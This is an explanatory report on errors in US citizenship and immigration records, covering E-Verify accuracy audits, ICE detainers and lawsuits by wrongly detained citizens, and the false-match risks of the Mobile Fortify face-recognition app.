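The worker bears the burden of proof from the start, and she depends on her employer to tell her so. When Westat studied the system again for its 2012 report, immigration staff could not change a final nonconfirmation after the ten-day deadline, even if the worker then proved that she was authorized to work.

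### What auditors found in the master file

In 2006, when Congress was considering making these checks compulsory, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked how reliable the Numident was. *Accuracy of the Social Security Administration's Numident File* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reports an audit of 810 randomly selected records from each of three groups: citizens born in the United States, citizens born abroad, and noncitizens. Auditors compared each record with the holder's original application and, where possible, with immigration records. They also ran the citizens' records and many of the others through the pilot. They found faults that could produce a wrong answer in 136 of the 2,430 records. Allowing for the size of each group, they estimated that 17.8 million of the file's 435 million records, or 4.1%, had such a fault.

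The 4.1% figure combines two opposite errors, wrongly flagging people and wrongly clearing them. Among the citizens born in the United States, 27 records were faulty. Four would have led to a wrongful flag, and the other 23 belonged to people who may have died but whom the pilot still confirmed as eligible to work. Dividing the auditors' estimate by type of error gives roughly 6 million records that would wrongly flag their holders and 12 million that could wrongly clear whoever used them. The auditors also tested 19 American-born people over 90 who drew no benefits and had no recorded death. The pilot cleared all of them for work, including one who would have been 134.

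About 3.3 million of the 6 million records had stale citizenship entries like Ines's. The audit's low fault rate for foreign-born citizens, 3.1%, does not reflect these errors because that group contained only people whom the file already listed as citizens. Naturalized citizens with stale entries were in the noncitizen group, where 57 of the 810 records (7%) had this fault. The file also contained the reverse error. According to immigration records, 62 of the 810 people it listed as foreign-born citizens were not citizens, although 43 of them were permanent residents and were allowed to work.

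The inspector general called the Numident generally accurate, which is fair for a file that exists mainly to credit people's wages. Outdated citizenship entries do little harm in that use, but they can cause harm when another office uses them to decide who may work or, since 2025, who may vote.

### Naturalized citizens

Westat measured how often E-Verify issued a tentative nonconfirmation to workers it eventually confirmed. Its 2009 evaluation separated citizens by place of birth, while its *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) grouped all citizens together.

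| Group | Wrongly flagged, April–June 2008 | Wrongly flagged, fiscal year 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Citizens | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| – born in the United States | 0.1% | – |
| – born abroad | 3.2% | – |
| Permanent residents | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Other noncitizens with permission to work | 5.3% | 4.2% |

E-Verify was about thirty times as likely to wrongly flag foreign-born citizens as American-born ones. The gap had been wider in early 2008, when the system wrongly flagged 7.0% of the foreign-born citizens it checked. That rate fell by more than half after E-Verify began searching naturalization records in May 2008.

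Some of the remaining errors arise because Form I-9 does not ask citizens for an immigration number. To protect naturalized citizens, officials did not want employers to learn who had naturalized. SAVE often lacks the number too, so the system has to find the naturalization record by Social Security number, which many older files lack, or by name and date of birth. The electronic records omit most naturalizations before the mid-1990s and many people who became citizens as children when a parent naturalized. In 2012 a certificate proving citizenship gained through a parent cost $600 and took between several months and a year. A passport was cheaper and quicker, but fewer than 10% of workers who said they were citizens showed one to their employer.

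From May 2008, naturalized citizens could resolve a mismatch by phone or fax with Citizenship and Immigration Services, and about half of those eligible did so. This cleared the case but left their Social Security record unchanged, so the same mismatch could recur when they next joined a company that used E-Verify. Westat recommended that the system stop flagging people for mismatches they had already resolved.

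### Who contests, and who never hears

Between April and June 2008, employers submitted about 1.7 million cases to E-Verify, and 3.6% of them led to a tentative nonconfirmation. Only about one in seven of the workers who received one contested it and won. In 2.1% of all cases, the employer recorded that the worker did not want to contest, and in another 1.0% the worker apparently said she would contest but never contacted the agency.

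Roughly 98% of workers who completed a contest succeeded. The agencies cleared 0.5% of all workers this way and rejected about 0.01%. Unauthorized workers have good reason not to contest, so the workers who did not would probably have succeeded less often. But some of them were lawful workers, and Westat tried to find out how many.

Researchers surveyed 2,320 employers online and visited 109. They reviewed the files of 1,246 flagged workers and interviewed 424. In the online survey, 98% of employers said they always told workers about a flag, but 170 of the 403 workers who answered the question said that nobody had told them. Some may have forgotten or already left, and an employer who had only corrected a typing error might have seen no need to mention it. But the employers' files partly support the workers' accounts, since 56 of 108 employers lacked the written notice for at least half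 of the flagged workers whose files the researchers reviewed. Many other companies refused a visit, and those that agreed were probably more likely to follow the rules.

Workers who did hear about the flag often lacked the information they needed to respond to it. Of the 142 who discussed the deadline, 35 said their employer had told them they had eight days, 48 had heard a wrong figure, and 59 had heard no figure.

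Some employers also punished workers for contesting E-Verify results, although the law forbids it. Of 161 workers who discussed their treatment, 59 reported some adverse action. They said employers had kept 36 of them from working during the contest, refused to hire 14 and dismissed four. Of 99 employers, 37 admitted taking such action.

Some of those refusals came from illegal checks on applicants. Companies may use E-Verify only on people they have already hired, but of the 257 workers who were sure whether they had been hired before the check, 114 said they had still been applicants. A company that rejects an applicant at that stage may never tell her that there was a flag to contest.

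Many of the workers who did resolve a flag spent little or nothing. Of 115 workers who discussed expenses, 47 had none and 28 spent $50 or less. In the worst case, a man lost almost seven months of work and paid lawyers to correct his papers, at a total cost of $6,700.

### Final results that were wrong

Westat estimated that about 6% of the final nonconfirmations in fiscal year 2009, or 11,948 out of 190,165, went to people who were entitled to work. It could not check each person's status, so it based the estimate on the assumptions that employers notified 70% of the lawful workers flagged and that 92% of those notified contested successfully.

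Those assumptions imply that E-Verify flagged about 33,700 lawful workers that year and that more than a third of them received a wrong final result. About 10,000 would never have learned of the flag, and about 1,900 would have known but not contested it, perhaps because they were leaving the job anyway. Westat calculated that if employers had told every flagged worker and explained how to contest the flag, 99% of final nonconfirmations would have been correct instead of 94%.

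The result depends heavily on the 70% figure, which is a compromise between what employers and workers said. In 2009 Westat considered anything from 60% to 80% plausible. The wrong share would be about 9% at 60% and about 4% at 80%.

Unconfirmed citizenship accounted for about 35% of the wrong final results. Another 33% came from names that differed from the Numident, usually because workers had changed their names through marriage, divorce or a court order and had not told the Social Security Administration. The least reliable kind of mismatch involved temporary visitors whose arrival number E-Verify could not find. About 94% of the final nonconfirmations in these cases went to lawful workers, because the government was still typing in paper arrival forms, which took 10 to 14 days at airports and seaports. Waiting two weeks and searching again would have avoided many of these errors.

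In cases that depended on immigration records, federal employees searched further databases before a flag reached the employer. Westat estimated that 90% of final nonconfirmations in these cases were correct, but that only 58% would have been without this search. The search gave the employees new evidence, which a reviewer who confirms a flag by rereading the same Social Security entry does not have.

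Staff at Social Security offices often resolved a worker's mismatch but did not record the result in the tracking system. Of the 7,700 workers who successfully contested a mismatch there in fiscal year 2009, about 4,600 avoided a final nonconfirmation only because E-Verify automatically searched the records again at the deadline. E-Verify ran this search only for workers whose employers had recorded the referral.

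### Unauthorized workers who pass

E-Verify also clears unauthorized workers, and in 2008 it did so more often than it flagged lawful ones. Westat estimated that out of every 1,000 cases, the system cleared 931 lawful workers, either at once or after the federal employee's search, and flagged seven. It cleared 33 unauthorized workers and flagged 29. About 54% of unauthorized workers passed, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. About one flag in five was wrong, close to the share in Texas's voter check.

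Most of the unauthorized workers who passed had probably used a real person's details. E-Verify can establish that a name, number and date of birth belong to someone who may work, but it usually cannot confirm that the applicant is that person. The photograph check was meant to help, but in its early form it covered only certain immigration documents and about 4% of workers. The 54% figure depends on how many unauthorized workers there were, which Westat had to infer from national estimates.

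Reducing wrongful flags can also let more unauthorized workers through. When E-Verify started searching naturalization records, it cleared 6,100 people in less than two months whom it would otherwise have flagged. Westat estimated that about 1,400 of them were unauthorized workers using naturalized citizens' identities, which leaves about 4,700 lawful workers who no longer had to contest a flag. That seems a good tradeoff, but a legislator who cares mainly about preventing unauthorized employment could reasonably disagree.

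### Are errors now rare?

The government has good evidence that E-Verify has improved. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* describes Westat's 2009 conclusions about lawful workers as positive. The measured rate of wrongful flags fell from 0.7% in 2005 to 0.3% in 2010, and the agency put it at 0.15% for fiscal year 2017, according to the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group. E-Verify may also reduce discrimination, because an employer who trusts the check has less reason to avoid applicants who seem foreign. In Westat's survey, 17% of employers said it had made them more willing to hire immigrants, and 2% said it had made them less willing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, told a House subcommittee in 2011, in testimony Westat cites, that agencies had improved E-Verify but that significant challenges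 remained.

Employers ran about 43.5 million E-Verify checks in fiscal year 2024, according to federal data reported by The Independent. The system automatically confirmed 98.3% of the workers and found about 1.5% not authorized. The remaining 0.2% or so were confirmed after acting on a mismatch. The automatic confirmation rate does not measure accuracy, because it includes unauthorized workers who used someone else's identity and would rise if more of them succeeded. NumbersUSA (2025), a group that campaigns for wider use of the system, nevertheless presents a nearly identical figure, 98.32%, as E-Verify's accuracy rate.

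The official rate of wrongful flags counts a flag as wrongful only if the worker contested it and won, so lawful workers who never heard about their flags are grouped with unauthorized workers. The measured rate for April to June 2008 was 0.5%, but when Westat allowed for uncontested errors, it estimated that E-Verify had initially failed to confirm 0.8% of lawful workers. Critics are right that the official rate is too low, but by this estimate fewer than one lawful worker in 100 was affected.

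The uncounted errors matter more for the final results, where they can cost people their jobs. The 1.5% whom E-Verify did not confirm in fiscal year 2024 amount to about 650,000 people. If 6% of those results were wrong, as Westat estimated for 2009, about 40,000 lawful workers received a wrong final result that year. The true share may well be lower because the records have improved, but it also depends on how often employers now pass on the notice. In written testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats in late 2025, a witness said that no externally reviewed error rate is available for the current system. Applying Westat's old rates to a nationwide mandate, the witness calculated that between 193,000 and 521,000 lawful workers would have to correct government records or risk losing their jobs.

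Westat also recommended that the government write to flagged workers itself, so that notice would not depend on the employer. It suggested more monitoring because, as of February 2011, the monitoring unit's work had not led the government to expel any employer from the program or refer one for enforcement.

A system fault can harm a worker even when the employer follows every rule. A notice on the E-Verify website describes an error affecting Social Security mismatches that employers referred between April 9 and May 5, 2025. Some of the affected workers may have received a final nonconfirmation after going to a Social Security office to correct their records.

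## American citizens held on immigration records

A lawful worker can lose her job because of a wrong result in E-Verify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the branch of the Department of Homeland Security that arrests and deports people, searches several of the databases E-Verify uses to decide whom to take into custody. ICE has no power to deport citizens, so its officers must first establish that a person is not a citizen, and the databases are often unreliable on citizenship.

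ICE finds many of the people it wants in local jails. It sends the jail an immigration detainer, a request to hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released so that ICE officers can pick them up. ICE issued about 732,000 detainers between October 2014 and March 2020.

### From a fingerprint to a hold

The fullest account of how ICE decides whether to issue a detainer comes from *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Los Angeles in May 2019. Much of the evidence concerned the Pacific Enforcement Response Center, an ICE office in Laguna Niguel, California. The center issued detainers around the clock for the Los Angeles region and after hours for 42 states and two territories. According to the *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the process for issuing a detainer had five steps.

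1. A local police force or jail takes an arrested person's fingerprints and sends them to the FBI.
2. Software compares the prints with the FBI's own file and with IDENT, a Homeland Security database that covers more than 237 million identities.
3. If IDENT contains a match, other software searches ten databases on immigration, travel, court cases and crime. It compiles a reply that includes a short statement about the person's immigration status.
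4. An analyst, who is a contractor and not an immigration officer, reads the reply and recommends whether to issue a detainer. She may search further but does not have to.
5. A deportation officer decides. If he issues the detainer, he sends it with an ICE arrest warrant, and no judge reviews either document.

Nobody at the center interviewed the person first.

A match in IDENT shows only that someone has dealt with Homeland Security before. The database includes citizens who applied for naturalization or joined a "trusted traveler" program. Fingerprint matching is very accurate, so the system usually finds the right person's records, and most problems come from what those records contain. The short statement in the reply can also be tentative. One reply in the trial evidence said that a visitor who had overstayed "may be in violation of immigration laws", and added that he appeared to have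 done so.

The detainer form has checkboxes for four grounds: a final deportation order, a pending deportation case, a fingerprint match with database records that indicate the person is deportable, or the person's own statements and other reliable evidence. An outdated record is most dangerous under the third ground, because officers can tick that box without speaking to anyone. A jail also needs its own authority to hold someone. ILRC (2025), an immigrant legal aid group, points out that many states let local officers detain people only on suspicion of a crime, and that being in the country unlawfully is generally a civil matter.

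### Citizens the databases miss

The United States has no national database of citizens born in the country or of people who became citizens through a parent. The second group's status is particularly hard to look up. A permanent resident under 18 becomes a citizen automatically when a parent is or becomes one, provided the child lives in the United States in that parent's legal and physical custody. The child does not have to apply or take an oath, so often no official makes a record. Some children born abroad are citizens from birth, depending on where their parents had lived. Citizenship can also depend on the parents' marriage, on who had custody and when, or on a grandparent's citizenship, and some people do not know that they are citizens.

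The databases that do exist have their own faults, several of which government auditors had already documented before the trial.

| Database | What it holds | Faults described at the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Central Index System | Basic immigration details and the location of each person's paper file | Wrong admission category for 12% of people in a 2012 government study |
| CLAIMS 3 | Applications for benefits such as permanent residence | Error rate close to 30%, according to people familiar with it; drops records after 15 years |
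| CLAIMS 4 | Naturalization applications | Drops records after 15 years |
| Arrival and Departure Information System | Foreign visitors' entries and exits | In a 2017 audit, more than 42% of the people it listed as overstaying had not overstayed |

ICE officials knew that immigration databases showed some citizens as deportable. In April 2012 David Marin, a senior official, wrote to headquarters that his colleagues were seeing more of these cases. He asked for a way to correct the Central Index System because it was "not easy" to get Citizenship and Immigration Services to change an entry. A month later he wrote about a man who said he had naturalized but was still listed in the system as a permanent resident, and added that such cases "occur frequently".

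Some detainers in evidence show how long an error can last. ICE issued one for a man who had naturalized in 1983, because none of its databases held his application. Another man became a citizen in February 2001 through his father, who had naturalized four months earlier. The government dropped a deportation case against him in 2013 because of his claim to citizenship, but ICE later issued a detainer for him. It lifted the detainer two weeks later, when a reviewer went through his file.

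ICE had better evidence available. Each immigrant's paper file, the A-file, holds the original documents, and staff can send it by express mail. An interview is better still, because some facts that decide citizenship exist only in the person's memory. Before 2008, ICE officers in prisons and some jails interviewed people before issuing detainers. The automated fingerprint check let ICE screen people in every jail that sent prints to the FBI, but it also let officers skip the interview.

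The judge compared this with SAVE and E-Verify, which at that time both sent doubtful cases to staff, who searched manually and checked paper records. He cited Westat's evaluation of E-Verify but misread its 58% figure as the share of eligible workers whom the automated stage could verify. The figure is the share of final nonconfirmations that would have been right without the staff searches. The correct reading supports his comparison better, because the relevant measure for a detainer is also the share of adverse results that are right.

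### How many citizens

ICE gave the court data on 12,797 detainers from May 2015 to February 2016. It had lifted 771 of them, or 6%, because the person was a citizen or could not be deported for some other reason. The records for 42 explicitly identify the person as a citizen. The 6% share is far below the share of wrongful flags among Texas voters, as expected, because noncitizens make up a much larger share of people with immigration records. But a person wrongly flagged in a jail loses her freedom immediately.

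The Government Accountability Office's *Immigration Enforcement* (2021) gives totals for the citizens it found in ICE's national data from October 2014 to March 2020.

| ICE action | Potential citizens | Citizenship unknown | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detainers | 895 | 1,841 | 729,738 |
| Arrests | 674 | 72 | 740,539 |
| Bookings into detention | 121 | 148 | 2,026,684 |
| Deportations | 70 | 42 | 1,358,512 |

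Potential citizens account for less than 1% of the cases in every row, and for about one detainer in 800. The auditors call these figures a baseline because they could count only people whose electronic records ICE staff had at some point changed to show the United States as the country of citizenship. ICE instructs officers to document their inquiries into citizenship, but it did not require them to update that field when they found evidence that someone was a citizen. Many put the evidence in a comments section that can run to several pages. Officials admitted that ICE had arrested, detained and deported people and later found evidence that they were citizens, and that they could not say how often this had happened.

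The gap in the data also makes repeat mistakes more likely. Officials told the auditors that anyone investigating the same person later would not easily notice the earlier finding. Border officers searching ICE's records face the same difficulty. ICE officials said the agency had not fixed this because Congress did not require it to and revising the policy would be an administrative burden. The department accepted the auditors' recommendation to collect the data systematically. Four years later, Foy and Maney (2025), in *More Than 170 U.S. Citizens Have Been Held by Immigration Agents*, reported that the government still did not track how often its agents hold citizens.

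ICE cancelled 665 of the 895 detainers, or 74%, but not all of these cancellations were corrections. In 367 cases, ICE recorded that the person was not deportable or that staff had interviewed a citizen. In 85, it cancelled the detainer because it had booked the person into detention. Another 181 cancellations have only a general code. ICE never cancelled the other 230 detainers.

Determining citizenship is hard, as the auditors acknowledge. Some foreigners falsely claim to be citizens to avoid deportation, and officials said that some citizens pretend to be foreigners because they expect to escape prosecution. ICE's written standard for releasing people is fairly generous. Its 2015 policy requires only evidence that tends to show citizenship, even if that evidence does not make citizenship more likely than not. Under the policy, officers should interview people in jail before issuing a detainer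 "to the extent feasible", but the Pacific center did not interview anyone.

### *Gonzalez v. ICE*

Gerardo Gonzalez was born in Los Angeles. After police there arrested him on a drug charge in 2012, an ICE officer searched databases, one of which wrongly listed his birthplace as Mexico, Courthouse News reported. ICE issued a detainer on December 31. It cancelled the detainer within hours after Gonzalez sued, but the case continued on behalf of other people facing detainers from the Los Angeles region.

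His lawyers relied on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers who hold someone on immigration grounds need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the prisoner is a deportable foreigner. In 2018 Judge André Birotte Jr. ruled that a foreign birthplace and the absence of any immigration record did not amount to probable cause. By then, ICE's own policy also prohibited relying on those facts alone.

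Police may rely on a database if doing so is reasonable, but after the trial Birotte found three faults in the ones ICE used. They recorded a person's status at one moment although status changes, they left out important information, and they were not designed to show whether someone was deportable. In February 2020 he barred ICE from issuing detainers based only on unreliable databases. In a second order, he barred it from sending detainers to states whose laws did not expressly let local officers make civil immigration arrests.

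The government appealed, and seven months later the Ninth Circuit cancelled both orders in *Gonzalez v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020). The judges said Birotte had made findings about only six of the 16 databases he said ICE used, and had been wrong to fault a database because it was designed for another purpose. He had also not asked whether ICE's decisions, as opposed to its databases, were systematically wrong. They sent the question back to him. On the second order, they held that the Fourth Amendment depends on probable cause, not on the limits of state law.

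The last criticism of the database findings is strong. An officer who checks several faulty databases may still reach the right answer most of the time, and the 6% of detainers that ICE later lifted do not clearly show otherwise. But that figure leaves out citizens whose claims nobody investigated, and ICE was not keeping the records needed for a better estimate.

On appeal, the judges let Gonzalez's lawsuit continue on behalf of the whole group and revived a claim that Birotte had rejected. They held that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral official to decide promptly whether there is probable cause to keep holding someone on a detainer. Judge Bridget Bade dissented because she thought Congress had barred courts from issuing such orders against immigration enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), ICE could keep issuing detainers while the case went on, but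 it owed the people it held a prompt decision on probable cause.

The two sides settled in November 2024. A court approved the settlement the next month, and it took effect on March 4, 2025, for five years. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), ICE may use the third and fourth checkboxes only if a senior official at Homeland Security headquarters, whom ICE neither hires nor supervises, reviews the decision. ICE must write down its reasons and submit every database result, including those that do not support its case. The review must normally happen within 48 hours. For some categories of people, officers must first interview the person or read the A-file.

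ICE did not have to create this system if it stopped issuing the two kinds of detainer. According to the National Immigrant Justice Center, one of the groups that brought the case, the offices covered by the settlement can now only ask a jail for advance notice of someone's release. Such a request does not authorize anyone to hold her. No court made a final ruling on whether the databases are reliable enough to justify a detainer. The settlement also excludes people with a deportation order or a pending case, so a citizen loses its protection once ICE mistakenly opens a case against her.

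### Davino Watson's hearing

ICE confused the father of Davino Watson, a Jamaican-born American, with another man. Watson came to the United States as a permanent resident in 1998 and became a citizen when his father naturalized in 2002, according to Midpage's *Watson v. United States* (2017). ICE officers never telephoned his father, although they had written a note to do so "to verify status", the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2017) reports.

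Watson was entitled to a hearing before an immigration judge, which is supposed to catch such mistakes. But the government does not provide lawyers in deportation cases, and at first he had none. The judge ordered his deportation, and Citizenship and Immigration Services initially refused him a certificate of citizenship. Jack Weinstein, the federal judge who later heard his claim for damages, thought a lawyer would probably have got him declared a citizen and released "almost immediately after he was arrested", Courthouse News (2017) reported.

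Watson instead spent 1,273 days in detention. ICE released him in rural Alabama, far from home and without money. It pursued the deportation case for another 14 months, and he waited 755 days more for proof of his citizenship, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center. He was homeless at times because he could not work without documents.

Anyone who sues the federal government for false imprisonment has two years to file a claim. Weinstein suspended that deadline for Watson because officials, including an immigration judge, had kept telling him that he was not a citizen, so he had no reason to think he could sue. LexisNexis (2015) reprints the reasoning. Weinstein awarded damages for only 27 of Watson's 1,273 days in detention, and Watson's lawyers tried to overturn that restriction.

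In *Watson v. United States* (2017), the Second Circuit took away that award as well. By two votes to one, the judges held that the two-year limit for suing had begun when Watson first went before the immigration judge, so it ran out while he was still locked up. His other claims also failed. One of them, for careless investigation, failed because the statute requires a counterpart in lawsuits between private people, and there was none. Judge Dennis Jacobs called the detention "arresting and disturbing" but said that precedent left no room for damages.

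In *Watson v. United States*, an immigration lawyer's commentary, Isaacson (2017) concludes that citizens must file for damages while their deportation cases are still open. Watson would have had to know that the time limit for filing was already running, and to sue the government for jailing a citizen even though an immigration judge had ruled that he was not one.

### Peter Sean Brown and the sheriff

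The error in Watson's case began with ICE's research into his father, whereas ICE mistook Peter Sean Brown for another man. Brown was born in Philadelphia and worked in Key West, Florida. In April 2018 the Monroe County sheriff's office jailed him for violating probation, and ICE sent a detainer meant for a deportable Jamaican. ICE's own records showed that it had also confused the two in 2005, according to Midpage's *Brown v. Ramsay* (2025).

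The jail could have settled the question of Brown's citizenship from its own file, which listed his birthplace as Philadelphia (SPLC's *Peter Sean Brown v. Richard A. "Rick" Ramsay*). Brown protested repeatedly and offered to prove he was a citizen. Staff wrote back that it was "not up to us to determine the validity of the ICE hold" and told him to take it up with his lawyer and ICE (Keys Weekly's *ICE in the Tropics*). The sheriff's office enforced every detainer without checking claims of citizenship, and it held Brown after a state court had ordered his release.

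ICE then moved him to Miami. According to ACLU of Florida's *Brown v. Ramsay*, he avoided deportation to Jamaica, a country he had visited once, because a friend sent a copy of his birth certificate to an ICE agent who acted on it.

When Brown sued in December 2018, Sheriff Rick Ramsay blamed ICE for the mistake (WLRN's *Keys man and US citizen sues Monroe sheriff over mistaken immigration detainment*). Brown's lawyers asked for a ruling without a trial in February 2020, and the court ruled on May 30, 2025, seven years after the detention. It held that ICE had lacked probable cause and that the sheriff's office had violated the Fourth Amendment. BET quotes the court as saying that the office could not "turn a blind eye" to the evidence of Brown's citizenship.

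The ruling rejects an excuse that also came up with SAVE, where each office left the checking to another. At least in that court, a jail that holds a person on another agency's record is now on notice that it shares responsibility for evidence in its own files. The decision came far too late to correct the error for Brown.

### Citizens stopped in the street

The detention of citizens has drawn much more attention since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, mostly because of arrests that did not obviously involve a database. The news organization ProPublica had counted more than 170 detained citizens by October 2025. ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained*, published on October 6, 2026, and updated on October 29, puts the total at 519.

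ProPublica's *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents* covers January 20, 2025, to October 21, 2026. Its reporters searched social media, court records and local news for cases. They required at least two sources for each incident they included, asked the Department of Homeland Security about it, and looked for related federal charges. They say the list is almost certainly an undercount.

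Agents accused more than 300 of the citizens of assaulting or obstructing them, usually around raids and protests. Fewer than half of them faced federal charges, and prosecutors dropped or judges dismissed many of those charges. These arrests may have been unjustified, but more accurate citizenship records would not have prevented them.

In more than 100 other cases, agents held people, nearly all of them people of color, after questioning their citizenship. Here too, the agents' disbelief often mattered more than any record. Leonardo Garcia Venegas, a construction worker in Alabama, shouted that he was a citizen as agents tackled him. They dismissed his REAL ID, a licence that Alabama issues only to citizens, as fake and kept him in handcuffs for more than an hour. Agents later detained him a second time and also rejected the card then, Common Dreams reported. In September 2026, agents in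 Evanston, Illinois, injured and detained a citizen who matched the description of someone they were looking for.

A reliable lookup of Garcia Venegas's card in the state's records might have helped him. Some agents do look people up by scanning their faces with a phone, but this method can produce errors too.

ProPublica's count is therefore weak evidence of how often databases cause wrongful detention, and it cannot simply be added to GAO's. ProPublica's sources would tend to miss a citizen who spends two extra days in a county jail on a detainer, since such cases seldom make the news. GAO's figures come from ICE's files and miss anyone whose citizenship an officer never recorded. Neither total estimates how many citizens immigration officers have held overall.

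How long agents hold people matters, whatever the cause. When the Supreme Court allowed agents to consider race in immigration sweeps in 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they would "promptly let the individual go" once they learned that someone was a citizen. ProPublica found that 36 citizens spent at least a day in custody without being able to reach a lawyer or their family, and that the government deported about a dozen citizens, most of them children. In one of the earlier cases, agents arrested George Retes, a combat veteran, on California's central coast and held him for three days without a lawyer (Foy 2025, *Immigration Agents Have Held More Than 170 Americans Against Their Will*).

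The Department of Homeland Security has said that it "is NOT arresting U.S. citizens by mistake". A few weeks after the first count appeared, Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told reporters that "no American citizens have been arrested or detained", according to ProPublica. Her statement is false even by the government's own account, because the department has defended individual arrests of citizens, including the one in Evanston, where it said the man had not obeyed lawful commands. The narrower claim, that it does not arrest citizens by mistake, is harder to test because the government does not keep count.

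In mid-October 2026 Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, a New Mexico Democrat, responded to ProPublica's reporting by introducing the Justice for Citizens Wrongfully Detained by ICE Act. *Citing ProPublica, Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Help U.S. Citizens Sue ICE* (Foy, 2026) reports that the bill would remove some legal protections that agents and the government have against lawsuits, set a minimum payment for citizens who win, and extend the time limit for suing. It would also take back unspent ICE funding from Trump's 2025 budget law, which makes Republican support unlikely. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

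A longer time limit might have saved Watson's award, and the prospect of paying damages could make agents more careful. But a citizen would still have to get out of custody and find a lawyer before any of these provisions could help her.

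## Face recognition in immigration stops: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration agents photograph a stranger and search government databases for the same face. An ICE detainer starts from fingerprints, which identify people very reliably, but an agent in the street may have only a photograph. A machine-learning model estimates whose face it is. If the model picks the wrong person, the agent mistakes that person's immigration history for the history of the person photographed.

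### How a face search works

Mobile Fortify searches for a face in a large collection of images, known as a gallery. This is a one-to-many search, unlike the one-to-one check a phone makes when it compares a face with a single stored one to unlock for its owner.

1. Software finds the face in the photograph, then crops and straightens it.
2. A neural network converts the face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on millions of photographs so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not.
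3. The software compares this template with the template of every gallery image and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It ranks the gallery images by score. The highest are the candidates.
5. It shows the user only candidates that score above a threshold, so a search can return several people or nobody.

The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. The top candidate is the closest face in the gallery, so if the person has no photograph there, every candidate is wrong. A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the search miss more people who are in the gallery.

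### Why the gallery and the photograph matter

Each comparison with a stranger's image carries a tiny risk of a false match, and a bigger gallery means more comparisons:

expected false matches per search = N × f

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where N is the number of images of other people in the gallery and f is the false-match rate, the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold.

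Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest a realistic value for f. NIST searches galleries of up to 12 million people. Its main comparison sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery produce a false match. With good mugshots, the best algorithms then miss fewer than 1% of the people who are in the gallery. A rate of 0.3% over 12 million images works out at one false match in about 4 billion comparisons.

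Reports of how many images Mobile Fortify draws on range from 200 million, in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, to more than 1.2 billion, in Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

| Images in the gallery | False-match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
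|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (passengers on one flight) | 1 in 1 million | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 12 million (NIST's test) | 1 in 4 billion | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 200 million | 1 in 4 billion | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | nearly 100% |

A false-match rate of one in a million is excellent for checking passengers at a boarding gate but far too high for searching 1.2 billion images. Even at the threshold from NIST's test, about a quarter of searches on a gallery that large would return at least one wrong person.

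These figures are rough. The app may search only part of the databases, and some algorithms adjust their scores to gallery size, so false matches can grow more slowly than the formula predicts. ICE does not appear to have published the app's threshold or its false-match rate.

A poor photograph adds to the risk because it lowers the score of the person's own stored image, so a lookalike can outrank it. Blur also removes the details that distinguish one face from another. Aman Bhatta and colleagues found in 2024 that blur and low resolution can significantly increase false identifications in one-to-many searches, a study cited in a court brief by NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers. Pictures from border cameras often show tilted faces, low contrast and poor resolution, and ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, expects photos taken on handheld phones in the street to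 be worse.

In a 2019 study of 189 face recognition algorithms, NIST found that one-to-one checks often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In one-to-many searches, false matches were more common for Black women, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference.

NIST tests face recognition algorithms, mostly on photographs of people who faced an official camera. Its results do not cover photographs agents take during arrests, the match threshold the agency chose, how agents handle uncertain matches, or errors in the record linked to a face. If an agent had scanned Ines Duarte, a correct match could still have led to her outdated citizenship entry.

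### What the app does

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Department of Homeland Security's border agency, developed Mobile Fortify. The app uses technology from the Japanese company NEC, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the immigrant-rights legal group Just Futures Law. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026). The public learned of the app the next month, when 404 Media reported on leaked emails in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The app's face search uses a system that ordinarily photographs travellers entering or leaving the country.

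According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the department's privacy threshold analysis, an internal review of the app, the agent takes a photograph and the app sends it to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone to capture fingerprints without contact, and the app compares them with IDENT, the database ICE uses for its detainers.

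A match can bring up a person's name, date of birth, nationality, immigration number, possible citizenship status and any deportation order. The app can use CBP's system for assessing travellers to draw on ICE's deportation files, the FBI's crime database, and records from Citizenship and Immigration Services and the State Department. Just Futures Law says it is unclear whether agents can search the photographs in all of these. It is also unclear whether agents see personal details for everyone who matches or only for people on the "Fortify the Border Hotlist". The department has not said who is on that list or why.

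ICE had used Mobile Fortify about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to the Tracking Project, which cites WIRED. The Department of Homeland Security keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even when they match nobody. Agents may scan people of any citizenship, and ICE does not let people refuse.

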